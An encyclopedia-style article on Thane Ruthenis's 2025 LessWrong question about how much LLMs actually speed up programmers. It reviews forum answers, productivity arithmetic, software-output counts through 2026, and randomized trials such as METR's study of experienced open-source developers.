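# Thane Ruthenis's 2025 question on how much LLMs speed up programmers

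## The question and the answers it drew

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write computer code, and programmers adopted them early. It is hard to establish how much more software programmers produce as a result. In early 2025, developers' own reports ranged from almost no gain to a tenfold one. On 4 March 2025, Thane Ruthenis posted the question *How Much Are LLMs Actually Boosting Real-World Programmer Productivity?* on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of advanced AI. He works on agent foundations, the theoretical study of goal-directed systems, and hopes to find a technical way to make very capable AI safe.

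LessWrong lets authors mark a post as a question, and readers can then submit answers, which the site keeps separate from ordinary comments, and vote on them. This question drew 52 comments, many from working programmers describing their own jobs. They volunteered, and nobody checked their figures. One of them pointed out that reports of tenfold speedups are also self-selected, since people who get nothing out of AI seldom post about it.

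At the time, programmers used LLMs through autocomplete tools such as GitHub Copilot, which suggested the next lines as they typed, and through chat windows, where they described a problem and copied the reply into the project by hand. Cursor, a code editor, combined the two and could also change several files at once. Claude Code had been out for about a week. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, describes it as Anthropic's "terminal coding agent", which lets Claude run tools in a loop on the user's machine. Such an agent plans, edits, runs and tests code over many steps. Copilot had about two million paying subscribers by August 2024, according to figures that one respondent quoted. Hardly anyone had used Claude Code for more than a few days, so most of the answers describe completion and chat.

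### Four quantities

"Ten times more productive" can mean several things, and much of the disagreement in the answers comes from people measuring different ones.

- *Coding speedup* is how many times faster a programmer gets a given piece of coding done with AI than without it.
- *Whole-job gain* is the rise in a programmer's total output once meetings, review, design and other non-coding work count too.
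- *Value gain* is how much more valuable a person's work is with AI, as opposed to how much faster the tasks go.
- *AI R&D acceleration* is the factor by which AI progress as a whole speeds up, which depends on computing power as well as labour.

One respondent's job shows how much the first three can differ. This programmer had spent about 10% of their time building mock-ups of user interfaces to show to stakeholders, and LLMs made that work roughly five times faster. If the mock-ups had stayed the same, 100 hours of work would have shrunk to 92, so a 5x coding speedup would have produced a whole-job gain of about 9%. But the hours hardly fell, because the programmer used the time saved to make more detailed, interactive mock-ups and put them through more rounds of revision. The programmer thought this made the products considerably better, which is a value gain that measuring hours alone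 would miss.

Usually, though, the error is to overstate the speedup. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for a dataset. The dashboard would have taken far longer by hand, so the speedup looks enormous, but the project barely needed it. This is an example of task substitution, in which people take on more of the tasks that AI speeds up, including ones not worth doing before. Task substitution also makes the phrase "how many times faster" ambiguous. It can refer to the tasks a programmer would have done without AI, or to the tasks they did with it. METR suspects that people answering productivity surveys at AI companies may have the second meaning in mind, which would inflate their figures.

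AI R&D acceleration is further removed from programmers' speed. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, distinguishes the hourly speedup on coding from the rise in a researcher's total output, and both from the pace of a laboratory's research as a whole. AI research depends on experiments, which need computing power that faster programmers don't supply.

### The argument and its exclusions

Ruthenis began with developers' claims that LLMs had made them five or ten times more productive. Coding assistants had been on the market for about two years, and he reasoned that if the whole industry had sped up that much, an ordinary software user would have noticed. He had felt roughly no effect. He did not see five to ten times as many useful features or programs worth using, and his existing software did not work five to ten times better.

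He could partly explain that. He thought the tools were fiddly for anything beyond routine additions, and most programmers would not bother to rearrange their whole way of working to benefit from them. A minority of skilled users could then gain a lot while the industry's total barely changed. But those users should have something to show for it, and he could not find it. He twice had Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes up its findings, look for examples. By his account, it found one that counted, the reworking of code written in COBOL, an old business programming language.

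He looked next at the AI companies, where expert LLM users should be most concentrated. Their products struck him as bare, offering a text box and a way to upload PDFs. Anthropic had taken a long time to support LaTeX, the standard notation for typesetting mathematics. He also wondered why the companies had not all offered a simple version of Deep Research a year and a half earlier.

Ruthenis asked which projects would not exist without LLMs. If nobody credited LLMs publicly, he wanted to know which projects had appeared faster than programmers could have built them before. He also asked whether any part of the software world was growing tenfold, and what would happen in the real world if every programmer got the boost that early adopters were reporting.

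He ruled out six kinds of evidence in advance:

- Reports of tenfold productivity that name no project. Twitter, he wrote, had plenty of these and few shipped products.
- Economic statistics showing some percentage rise in productivity, which could have many causes, an investment bubble in LLMs among them.
- Counts of how much more code programmers are writing, since AI may simply be producing padding.
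- Layoffs and the trouble junior developers have finding work, which may mostly reflect a return to hiring levels from before the pandemic.
- Toy examples, such as yet another clone of the game Snake.
- LLM wrappers, meaning products whose function is to pass a user's request to an LLM. He wanted ordinary software that LLMs had helped someone build faster or better.

The rule on code volume excluded some of the most striking figures in the replies. One respondent cited a report that LLMs had generated 95% of the lines of code at a quarter of the companies in the Winter 2025 intake of Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups. Another said that AI was generating 25% of the code at Google. Neither figure measures how much more the companies produced.

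The rule excluding LLM wrappers is harder to defend as a neutral filter, because the programmers quickest to adopt LLMs were also the most likely to be building products that used them. One respondent was running three projects at once, when before Cursor there would have been time for only one. The two tools this respondent had shipped or was finishing summarised and analysed text for customer support, so the rule excluded them, though the time saved was presumably just as real. The rule does make sense if the aim is to find out whether LLMs help with software in general, because demand for AI products would exist even if AI were useless for building them.

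Several respondents disputed the inference that if users see no change, there is no large change. One reasoned that if programmers had worked five times faster for the past year, the world would have received five years of software progress in that year, but did not feel that software had changed very much between 2017 and 2022 either. Another said that small teams had been beating established vendors in cloud services, and admitted to not having noticed until several people pointed it out. A third calculated that if ten people in a company of 1,000 become ten times as productive, total output rises by only about a tenth. Another respondent spread a threefold gain over five years of gradual adoption and got roughly 25% a year, which is large but easy to overlook from outside.

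These replies seriously weaken the evidence from Ruthenis's impression as a user, because a person's sense of whether software is improving is too imprecise to rule out a twofold gain, and perhaps even a fivefold one that has lasted only a year. They do much less to answer his request for cases, since someone who had finished ten years' work in one would know it whether or not the public noticed. He pressed this point in a reply, arguing that the best engineers are keen to improve their methods and should be the first to benefit, and asking whether anyone had watched a particular colleague become ten times more prolific. The responses didn't identify such a colleague, but gave reasons why strong engineers might gain less, chiefly that something other than coding already limits them.

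### The theory of no net gain

To provoke answers, Ruthenis offered a "tentative conspiracy theory" that LLMs mostly do not raise programmers' productivity at all. He cited Cunningham's Law, the internet maxim that the surest way to get a right answer is to post a wrong one. The theory combines five claims that could be true or false separately.

He suggested that programmers spend the hours they save by generating code on fixing and untangling it. Over a longer period, an LLM can build up a codebase until it is too large and complex for the model to handle, and the programmer then finds that the architecture makes no sense and has to start again from nothing. If both claims held in general, the coding speedup would disappear once the time spent on repairs was counted.

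His next two claims are about the value of the software produced, and they would hold even if the coding speedup were large. The first is that new software made with LLMs consists mostly of trinkets and proofs of concept that nobody uses. The second is that the extra code in useful applications mostly adds bloat or services no one needed, and that these products get worse because their makers write them more lazily.

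The last claim explains why so many programmers would report the opposite. Asking for something in plain English and immediately getting code that half works feels like magic, so people fail to track how long they later spend integrating and repairing the code, or how much of it they end up using. One respondent described a colleague who swore they were many times more productive but had become so unreliable that others were quietly trying to keep the colleague out of their workflows. The same respondent thought the mechanism was quite general: people see that they finished a task fast, but the extra work it causes later often falls on somebody else, with nothing to show where it came from.

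Respondents objected most directly to the claim about throwaway software. The programmer with the interface mock-ups replied that code can be worth having even if someone will throw it away. The mock-ups support this, since they were meant to be looked at and discarded on the way to a better product. Whether a discarded program was a trinket depends on what its author learned from it, which a count of the programs still in use doesn't measure.

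Ruthenis had begun to find the theory compelling, though he felt it could not possibly be true. He guessed that the overall boost was 10–30%, a whole-job gain in the terms above. He also allowed for fixed savings when a programmer enters an unfamiliar field, and for the occasional one-off job such as a trivial reworking of existing code. LLMs had helped him with minor features and with getting started in unfamiliar areas. He expected the gain to stay about that size until AI could manage long projects by itself, a forecast in line with the more general pessimism of *A Bear Case*, which he posted the next day.

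### The estimates and the projects

Respondents were readier with percentages than with projects. The table gives the main estimates in the answers, together with what each seems to measure.

| Estimate | What it measures | Work behind it |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Whole-job gain | Mainly design documents and changes to a large codebase; 10x on quick scripts, a small part of the job |
| About 10% | Whole-job gain | Much time spent working out requirements with product managers and clients; LLMs serve mostly as documentation and search |
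| 10–30% | Whole-job gain | Many times faster on a few tasks, including interface mock-ups; no notable gain on most |
| About 20% | Average over all work | 10x on small tasks or unfamiliar ground; weak help with data science and algorithms |
| 20–50% | Software development generally | No breakdown |
| 1.2x, then 1.5x, then over 2x | Not stated | One user's experience of successive Claude models, the last of them with Claude Code |
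| 2–5x, and at least 5x | Coding speedup | Cursor's suggestions and unit tests, respectively, in the language Go |
| 5–10x | Coding speedup, hypothetical | Python tests, throwaway data displays and code connecting one service to another |

The large and small numbers often come from the same person. The respondents who reported overall gains of 5% and 20% both reported a tenfold speedup on particular tasks. A developer who reports 10x and one who reports 10% may therefore have gained the same amount in total. Willison (2025), an enthusiast for AI-assisted programming, wrote that August that he had never found the tenfold claims convincing. He estimated that LLMs made him two to five times more productive at typing code into a computer, which is a small portion of his work as a software engineer.

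Even the 5–10x estimate in the bottom row is conditional. The respondent who gave it was unsure of the overall gain, because coding was only part of the job, but thought someone who only had to work through a given list of things to build would probably be 5–10x faster than two years earlier. For basic coding with Cursor, the same respondent claimed a gain of at least 40%, "probably a lot more".

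Respondents who were clearly describing their whole job gave estimates close to Ruthenis's own guess. The user of successive Claude models fits this pattern less well. That respondent reported a speedup of about 1.2x with Claude 3.5, 1.5x with the version users nicknamed 3.6, and "solidly over 2x" with Claude 3.7 and Claude Code together, with larger gains on easy, well-documented kinds of task in unfamiliar areas. The model and the tool changed at the same time, so their effects can't be separated, and the last figure is one person's impression after a very short trial. Still, this is the only response in the thread that follows one programmer through several generations of tools, and the speedup rises each time. The lower figures, from people who mostly had not yet used an agent, may have been accurate but already going out of date.

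Respondents described few concrete projects. One had used Claude as a critic and design partner for a game engine, written in Rust, that plays the board game Azul, but rarely kept the code Claude generated. Another had written an open-source coding agent and reported a massive boost from using it. Other people could try that tool, but it falls under the exclusion because it is a product built around an LLM. An amateur forecaster could now run dozens of statistical simulations an hour instead of two or three. That is a striking change in one person's work, but it produced no new software for others. Perhaps the most dramatic testimony came from a developer known on X as xjdr, whose posts another respondent passed on. The developer reported running several Claude Code sessions in parallel and producing about 10,000 lines of code a day on each of three projects, with some 90% of it free of "slop",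 but did not name the projects in the quoted posts.

A self-described layman, whose only previous program had been a childhood exercise, claimed to be building complete applications. A respondent repeated Ruthenis's argument in reply. If even 50,000 people without training could do the same, large numbers of simple, useful, single-purpose apps should be appearing every couple of months, and the respondent did not see this happening. The respondent concluded that either the layman was overstating what the tools could do or the apps were demonstrations that nobody wanted.

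The best-documented case came from the reader who estimated a 5–10x speedup. They had just built a Python project of about 14,000 lines in around three days, with a server, a user interface they called rubbish, and some fairly complicated calculations. They thought it would have taken at least a week without LLMs, and probably a month. This is close to what Ruthenis asked for, a specific piece of work with the time it took and the time it would have taken without LLMs, but the second figure is a guess and the project is unnamed. Another reader asked whether the saved time had gone into lower prices, more paid projects, avoiding a hire, or more leisure. The first reader was running more projects in parallel, had more work than before, and was spending the saved time on review.

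## Does faster coding produce more software?

A programmer who codes faster still has to do the rest of the job at the old speed. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the size of the effect. If a share *p* of the job becomes *s* times faster and everything else takes as long as before, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. For the respondent whose interface mock-ups took up 10% of the job and went five times faster, that comes to 1 / (0.9 + 0.02), or 1.087, hence the gain of about 9%.

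By the same formula, a 10x speedup produces a 10% overall gain if it applies to about 10% of a programmer's job, and a 30% gain if it applies to about 26%. Ruthenis's guess of 10–30% is therefore compatible with the tenfold claims, provided that AI achieves that speedup on only about a tenth to a quarter of the job.

If AI speeds up a share *p* of a job, the whole job can get at most 1 / (1 − *p*) times faster, however fast that share becomes. A fivefold overall gain therefore requires AI to speed up at least 80% of the work. One respondent estimated that hardly anyone spends more than about 70% of their time on the core of their job, and that the tasks AI makes ten times faster rarely take up more than half the job. A 10x speedup on half the job makes the whole job 1.8x faster, and on 70% it makes it 2.7x faster.

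These figures hold only if the rest of the work doesn't grow, but generated code needs reviewing. Suppose a programmer gets the 10x speedup on 26% of the job and then spends an extra 10% of their old working time on review. The overall gain falls from 30% to 15%, and it disappears if the extra review reaches 23%.

### Bottlenecks between people

In a firm, people other than programmers do much of the non-coding work. One respondent imagined a task that needs a day each from a business analyst, a programmer and a tester. If all three are busy full time, making the programmer five times faster adds nothing to the firm's output, because the analyst and the tester can't keep up. The respondent thought that firms would have to rebuild their processes to benefit and that only some had started.

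Ruthenis replied that start-ups run by early adopters could organise their work around LLMs from the beginning, and that AI labs should reorganise quickly. Yet he had not heard of a start-up shipping a five-year project in one year, or of a new firm taking the business of established firms ten times its size. Another reader answered that a company can't reorganise its customers, whose feedback often determines how fast it can work. That is a good answer for start-ups selling to businesses, but it explains less about AI labs, whose engineers use their own tools and can report problems the same day.

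Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the gain remains at each stage of production. They combined the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for hosting code, with records of their AI use. They then compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similar ones who had not. Commits, the batches of changes that developers save, rose by 40% with autocomplete, by a cumulative 140% with interactive agents and by 180% with autonomous ones. But the 180% rise in commits was accompanied by only 50% more projects and 30% more releases.

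Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, where zero would mean that extra AI effort is useless without matching human effort. Review is one likely bottleneck. According to METR's *Notes*, a page of research updates, recent agents wrote fixes for a benchmark of real software problems, and maintainers would refuse to merge roughly half of those that passed the automated tests.

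### Gains too small to notice

Respondents who thought large gains could escape notice argued that either only a few programmers were much faster or the gains were arriving gradually. Their arithmetic holds up, but the two explanations imply different changes in total output. A tenfold gain confined to 1% of programmers would add only 9% and could go unnoticed indefinitely, but the same gain among 10% of them would nearly double output. Gradual gains compound, and at the 25% a year that one respondent calculated, output doubles in a little over three years. If that growth began in early 2023, when coding assistants were new, output should have doubled by about the middle of 2026. Counts of new software give some indication of whether that happened.

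### Old tasks, new tasks and value

More software need not mean proportionally more value, because people change what they make when some of it becomes cheap. In May 2026 METR (2026) separated three measures of what it calls uplift, the gain from using AI:

- *Uplift on old tasks* is how many times faster people could do the work they did before AI.
- *Uplift on new tasks* is how many times longer the work they do now would take without it.
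- *Uplift in value* is how many times more their work is worth after they have rearranged their time.

In METR's example, an engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and writing pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase. Each document or pull request takes an hour, so the engineer finishes four of each a day. AI then halves the time a pull request takes. The engineer still spends four hours on each activity, and now writes four documents and eight pull requests. The original day's work would take six hours with AI instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, an uplift of 50%.

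The gain in value lies in between, depending on how well extra pull requests substitute for extra documents. If the day's value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises by 41%. METR also gives a more extreme case in which a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI. The same reasoning applies to the mock-ups if the programmer still spent 10% of the time on them and got five times as much done.

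| Case | Old tasks | Value | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests 2x faster, half the day | +33% | +41% | +50% |
| Pull requests 5x faster, half the day | +67% | +124% | +200% |
| Mock-ups 5x faster, a tenth of the job | +9% | +17% | +40% |

The value figure for the mock-ups uses the same formula but gives them a tenth of the weight. That programmer could honestly report either 9% or 40%.

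Amdahl's law limits how much faster programmers can finish their old tasks, but not how much more value they can produce. Kwa uses a standard economic formula to calculate that if coding was half the job and code output rises eightfold, the overall gain is about 2.8x, although Amdahl's law would cap it at 2x. The better mock-ups suggest that rearranging one's work can be a real benefit.

AI can also produce large speedups that are worth very little. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, the mathematical companion to METR's note, use the term "Cadillac task" for something that people do only because AI has made it quick. One of the two began building personal apps with Claude Code once a model could produce a working one in a single attempt. Apps that would have taken months now took minutes, but they consider the gain in value modest, citing as evidence that he had built almost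 no such apps before. For tasks like these, uplift on new tasks can exceed uplift in value by any factor.

The ordering depends on people dividing their time sensibly and knowing how much AI helps with each task. The simplest version also assumes that doubling the amount of every kind of work doubles its value. The philosopher Toby Ord criticised the assumptions about value. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, the reply was that the main conclusion holds under broader assumptions. The assumption about knowledge seems weaker in practice. METR concedes that people act on the uplift they perceive, and that mistakes or poor incentives could reverse the order. A programmer who overrates AI could spend so long on low-value work that the total value of their work rises by less than Amdahl's law implies, or even falls. METR's survey of technical workers therefore asked about value and speed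 separately.

### The missing shovelware

In September 2025 a developer named Mike Judge put Ruthenis's question more bluntly: if so many developers had become extraordinarily productive, "where is the flood of shovelware?" Shovelware is low-quality software produced in bulk. Searls's *I've got your shovelware right here* (2025) quotes Judge as expecting to see "10,000 Tetris clones on Steam", the online games shop, but he published data showing no such surge. He had also measured his own productivity with and without AI and found no statistically significant difference, according to FlowingData's *Lack of promised coding productivity with AI tools* (2025).

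Judge's test was easier to pass than Ruthenis's, because bad software would also have counted. The lack of a surge in new software was therefore better evidence against a big coding speedup, since it couldn't be explained by saying that the new programs existed but were useless. Searls objected that much of the data ended around March or April 2025, which is when he thought the tools became good.

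For a while, later data still supported Judge's view. On 12 March 2026, Gallagher and Dimmendaal reported in *So where are all the AI apps?* that there had been no general surge on PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. They traced spikes in new packages to spam and malware. They then checked how often developers released new versions of the 15,000 most downloaded packages. Popular packages about AI had 21 to 26 releases in their first year, compared with about ten for other popular packages. The one clear burst of activity was therefore in the kind of software that Ruthenis had largely excluded. Its developers may have been better at using AI, or investors may have been paying for more of their time, and Gallagher and Dimmendaal couldn't tell which mattered more.

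Within weeks they had to add an update, because developers had created over 25,000 new packages in March 2026, nearly double the figure for March 2025. In February, Walker (2026), in *The shovelware cometh*, had already noted a "hockey stick" in the number of projects people were showing off online, and attributed the delay to the time models, tools and users take to improve.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) compiles counts up to the autumn of 2026 and shows the same change in several places. The estimates for Apple's App Store come from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, as reported in *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%* (Sellers, 2026) and *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* (Mendes, 2026).

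| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New App Store apps | About 600,000 in all of 2025 | About 560,000 in the first half of 2026, double the year before | Sellers |
| App Store downloads | – | Up 2% in the first half of 2026 | Mendes |
| New packages for the language Rust | Growing 19% a year before February 2025 | Growing 123% a year since | Malo and colleagues |
| Code uploads ("pushes") to GitHub | Growing 15% a year on average | Up 80% in the first quarter of 2026 | Malo and colleagues |
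| Projects posted to Show HN, a showcase for programmers | 823 a month in early 2022 | 3,846 a month over the past year | Malo and colleagues |

These figures show the surge in new software that Judge and Ruthenis had looked for roughly a year earlier. Its timing fits the spread of coding agents better than that of chatbots. Malo and colleagues found that growth in new Python and Rust packages slowed in the two years after ChatGPT's release. The later acceleration remained when they excluded Rust packages with only one published version and Python projects with no second release within 90 days, so one-off uploads don't account for all of it. They caution that spam and changes in the stores' rules could still contribute.

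The counts can't be used to work out the gain per programmer, however, because more people are also programming. GitHub added 13.7 million developer accounts in the first quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 5.9 million per quarter in 2023 and 2024. One respondent in March 2025 had expected roughly this, with small gains for people who already had a codebase and a rush of new projects from people who could barely code.

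The App Store figure also has a precedent. Appfigures' *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025) puts the peak at over a million new apps in 2016, when people wrote them by hand. At the current pace, 2026 will finish only slightly above that. TechSpot describes most of the new apps as apparently low-quality.

The 2% rise in downloads fits that description, and Demirer and colleagues likewise found moderately more new apps across four marketplaces but no increase in total use. This is the best evidence so far for Ruthenis's suspicion about trinkets. But total use is an imperfect measure of value. People have limited time to spend on their phones, and a better app that replaces a worse one leaves the total unchanged. The total also excludes private tools built for one office. Malo and colleagues cite an organisational survey in which 32% of respondents said their organisation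 had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the functions with coding agents. In the US national accounts, however, bought packaged software grew from 46.3% of software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, so any shift from buying software to building it was still too small to show there.

### Effort and discoveries

Counting programs doesn't measure how much work went into each. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to estimate the work that went into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose code is public. Epoch used three AI models to estimate how long each accepted pull request would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, then added up the hours for each of 41 core contributors on each day they contributed. In the second quarter of 2026, the total exceeded 24 hours on 8% of these contributor-days. The share was 2% a year earlier, based on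 only 101 contributor-days, and about 1% in the second half of 2025.

So some engineers now have days that no unaided person could match, but these are still exceptions. On three quarters of the days, the output was estimated at under 12 hours of unaided work, whereas somebody working at ten times the normal rate would produce about 80 hours' worth in an ordinary day. Contributors may have done other work outside this repository, which would make the totals too low. But Epoch AI treats its estimate as an upper bound on the time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less or built differently. In METR's terms, the estimate measures uplift on new tasks. The judges' estimates also varied, with the highest for a typical pull request 2.5 times the lowest.

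Another approach is to ask whether software is improving faster. METR's *Q* (August 2026) collected public records of discoveries and looked for a change of pace around January 2026. Mathematics had probably sped up, though METR found the change hard to measure. Reports of security vulnerabilities had risen sharply, while seven series tracking the efficiency of algorithms showed no clear acceleration.

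Some of those seven come close to Ruthenis's complaint that his existing software did not work any better. Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, has gained about 50 rating points a year on fixed hardware since 2013, and the rate hasn't changed. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, became 13% faster in its 2022 release and only 0.6% faster in 2025, though its next annual release could differ. METR calls the absence of acceleration "somewhat of a puzzle", given recent results from using LLMs for optimisation. It suggests that people may have spent much more on finding vulnerabilities, that LLMs may suit some problems better than others, or that AI companies may be keeping their improvements secret.

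### Three fast projects

Ruthenis wanted named projects that were useful in themselves and had appeared too quickly for programmers to have built them unaided. The Craft suite easily meets the speed requirement. Malo and colleagues describe it as an open-source attempt to reimplement twelve major programs, including Photoshop, Word, Excel and AutoCAD. It grew to 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days of public development, and at least 61% of its commits list an AI as co-author. It is ordinary software and much more than a toy, but its own roadmaps classify nine of the applications as alpha and three as pre-alpha, with a median readiness for real work of 50%. The developers were also copying finished products, so much of the work of deciding what to build had already been done. The suite is hard to dismiss as evidence of coding speed, but it has yet to show that this speed produces useful software.

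The company Hiverge set a record with an AI system that cut the time needed to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, by about 23% from 2.59 seconds. Anyone can check the result, and it beat everything people had managed. But METR notes that the improvement was not outstandingly large compared with those of earlier records in the same contest, so it does not look impossible without AI.

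The search for security flaws comes closest to what Ruthenis asked for. OpenSSL, a library that encrypts a large part of internet traffic, disclosed six vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 by 5 August 2026, about eleven times the previous rate. METR could confirm AI's role in 18 of the 39. At cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, the count rose from nine to 36 in under half a year. This part of the software world has grown tenfold, and the results matter to people with no interest in AI. Bug-hunting also avoids most of the bottlenecks that slow other projects, because a researcher can test whether a flaw is real without waiting for a customer.

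Many of the vulnerabilities found are minor. Of the 15 cURL vulnerabilities that credit AI, 12 were in the lowest severity category. Known attacks using such flaws have risen far less than disclosures, although attacks can lag by months. The rise in disclosures also reflects money, not only speed. Anthropic alone has pledged up to $100 million in model credits for finding and fixing such flaws. The disclosure counts don't include the hours researchers spent per bug, so they can't be used on their own to calculate a gain in productivity.

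## Measured speed and felt speed

To find out whether AI makes programmers faster, researchers have to compare work done with and without it. One respondent to Ruthenis's question searched for such studies and listed three, but warned of having checked the studies' methods only briefly.

### The evidence in March 2025

DORA, a Google research programme, surveys technical workers every year about how their organisations deliver software. Harvey and DeBellis (2024) estimated in *Highlights from the 10th DORA report* that as AI adoption rose, delivery throughput fell by 1.5% and delivery stability by 7.2%. Throughput is roughly how often and how quickly a team gets changes into use, and stability is how rarely those changes fail. In the same survey, more than a third of respondents said AI had raised their productivity at least moderately. Both findings could be true if individuals got faster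 while their teams released larger, riskier batches of code, but a survey can only show a correlation between AI use and worse delivery. In the next year's edition, Google Cloud reported that higher AI adoption was associated with higher throughput but still with lower stability.

Uplevel (2024), a company that analyses data on engineering teams, compared 351 developers before and after they got access to GitHub Copilot, alongside 434 similar developers without access. The data came from the first months of 2023 and of 2024. Pull requests went through 1.7 minutes faster, which Uplevel called inconsequential, and developers completed no more of them. The bug rate rose by 41% among those with access. The respondent described this group as using Copilot, but according to the notes to Uplevel's *Can Generative AI Improve Developer Productivity?*, the company knew only who had access. If many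 of them rarely opened the tool, the comparison understates any gain among those who did, and it would be harder to attribute so many extra bugs to Copilot. Uplevel calls the results observational and "not causal".

The experiments with Copilot at three companies are better evidence, because the developers who got the tool first were randomly chosen. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed data on 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Around 30–40% of the engineers never tried Copilot. Cui and colleagues used the random offers of access to estimate that those who did try it completed 26% more pull requests a week because of it. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 46%.

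The estimates for the individual companies are much noisier. They are 27% for Microsoft, 18% for Accenture and 54% for the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's is statistically distinguishable from zero. Accenture abandoned a further experiment after a large layoff, and including a rough estimate from it lowers the combined figure to 21%. At Microsoft, junior developers gained 40% and senior ones 7%, though that difference could be due to chance.

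Cui and colleagues found a 26% gain, which is within Ruthenis's range of 10–30%. They counted what developers finished in ordinary working weeks, so the figure is closer to a gain across the whole job than to a speedup in coding alone. It is evidence against Ruthenis's theory of no net gain, unless developers with Copilot were splitting the same work into smaller pull requests.

### METR's trial

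METR avoided that problem by having developers define their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe the trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years.

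Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and split large ones into pieces of no more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they could choose any tool or none, and most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Otherwise, they had to avoid generative AI. They usually recorded their screens, submitted the code for the project's normal review, and reported how long they had worked, including on changes reviewers requested. Between February and June 2025 they completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden.

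METR estimated the effect with this equation:

log *T* = α + β·*AI* + δ·log *F* + ε

*T* is the time the task took, *AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and *F* is the developer's forecast of the time needed without AI. Including the forecast adjusts for the size of each task, which mattered because the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder. Those tasks took 34% longer on a simple comparison of averages and 19% longer after the adjustment, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% for the adjusted figure.

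The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Economists and machine-learning experts expected cuts of 39% and 38%. After finishing, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20%. They were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest (forecast and actual times had a correlation of about 0.6), but they were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

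The screen recordings show that when AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing the output, and doing nothing visible on screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of the code changes that Cursor generated, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to AI code. Developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI code.

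This strongly supports Ruthenis's claim that programmers misjudge how much AI speeds them up. It also fits his suggestion that they spend the hours they save on repairs, at least within a single task. But the trial doesn't test the rest of his theory. Two-hour tasks are too short to show whether a codebase built with an LLM gradually becomes too tangled to maintain. The developers were improving established programs, so their results don't show whether new software made with LLMs consists mostly of trinkets. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI, which could be a sign of bloat, but the difference was not statistically significant.

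### Objections to the trial

Sixteen developers is a small sample, and the interval only just excludes zero. METR got similar results with other statistical models and when it used the length of the screen recordings instead of reported hours. These checks make a measurement error less likely, but they can't show that another 16 people would have got the same result. Individual results are too noisy to interpret. The estimate for one participant, who works on the software behind LessWrong, ranged from a 200% slowdown to a 40% speedup.

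METR also paid participants $150 an hour, which gave them a reason to take their time. But the rate was the same with or without AI, so this alone wouldn't make the AI tasks slower. METR decided against paying a bonus per task because developers might have split up their work or lowered their standards.

A more important limitation is that the developers knew their code extremely well. Becker and colleagues accept this, and found moderate evidence that AI slowed people down more on the kinds of task they knew best. One developer who had never used Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when someone saves or uploads changes, thought a task involving them would have taken three hours longer without AI. Becker and colleagues consider their results compatible with substantial speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. Several of Ruthenis's respondents reported their largest gains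 in those situations, so the trial doesn't refute their reports.

Critics also argued that the participants had too little practice. Willison (2025) noted that 56% of them had never used Cursor and argued that such tools have a steep learning curve. METR replied that nearly all had used LLMs before, and that those who already knew Cursor slowed down about as much as those who didn't. It also found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

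Only one developer appeared to have more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, and that person was faster with AI. This was the critics' best evidence, but it weakened after publication, when a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. AI had slowed this developer down, and with both included, the estimated speedup for experienced users falls from about 25% to roughly zero. Two people are too few to show how much practice helps, but the data no longer suggest that 50 hours is enough for AI to speed developers up.

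Quentin Anthony gained the most of the 16 participants, with a speedup of 38%. According to The Decoder (2025), he uses Gemini to understand code and Claude to restructure and debug it, and he prefers to control exactly what each model sees. His skill may explain the result, but the estimates are so noisy that at least one of the 16 developers would probably have done well by luck.

The maintainer of jsdom, a project that reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript, doubted that inexperience explained much. They had hardly used agents before the trial but found Cursor's agent easy to learn. However, it did not follow the conventions of the million-line codebase, even with examples in neighbouring folders, and got stuck on simple tasks such as alphabetizing filenames. Gemini kept adding a constant that did not exist in the web standard it was supposed to implement. The maintainer found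 writing dozens of similar tests more fun with AI, because getting the agent to do everything became a kind of game, but did not think it was faster. They thought it would be better to run all nine of their AI-allowed tasks in parallel and review one agent's work while the others continued, which the trial was not designed to measure.

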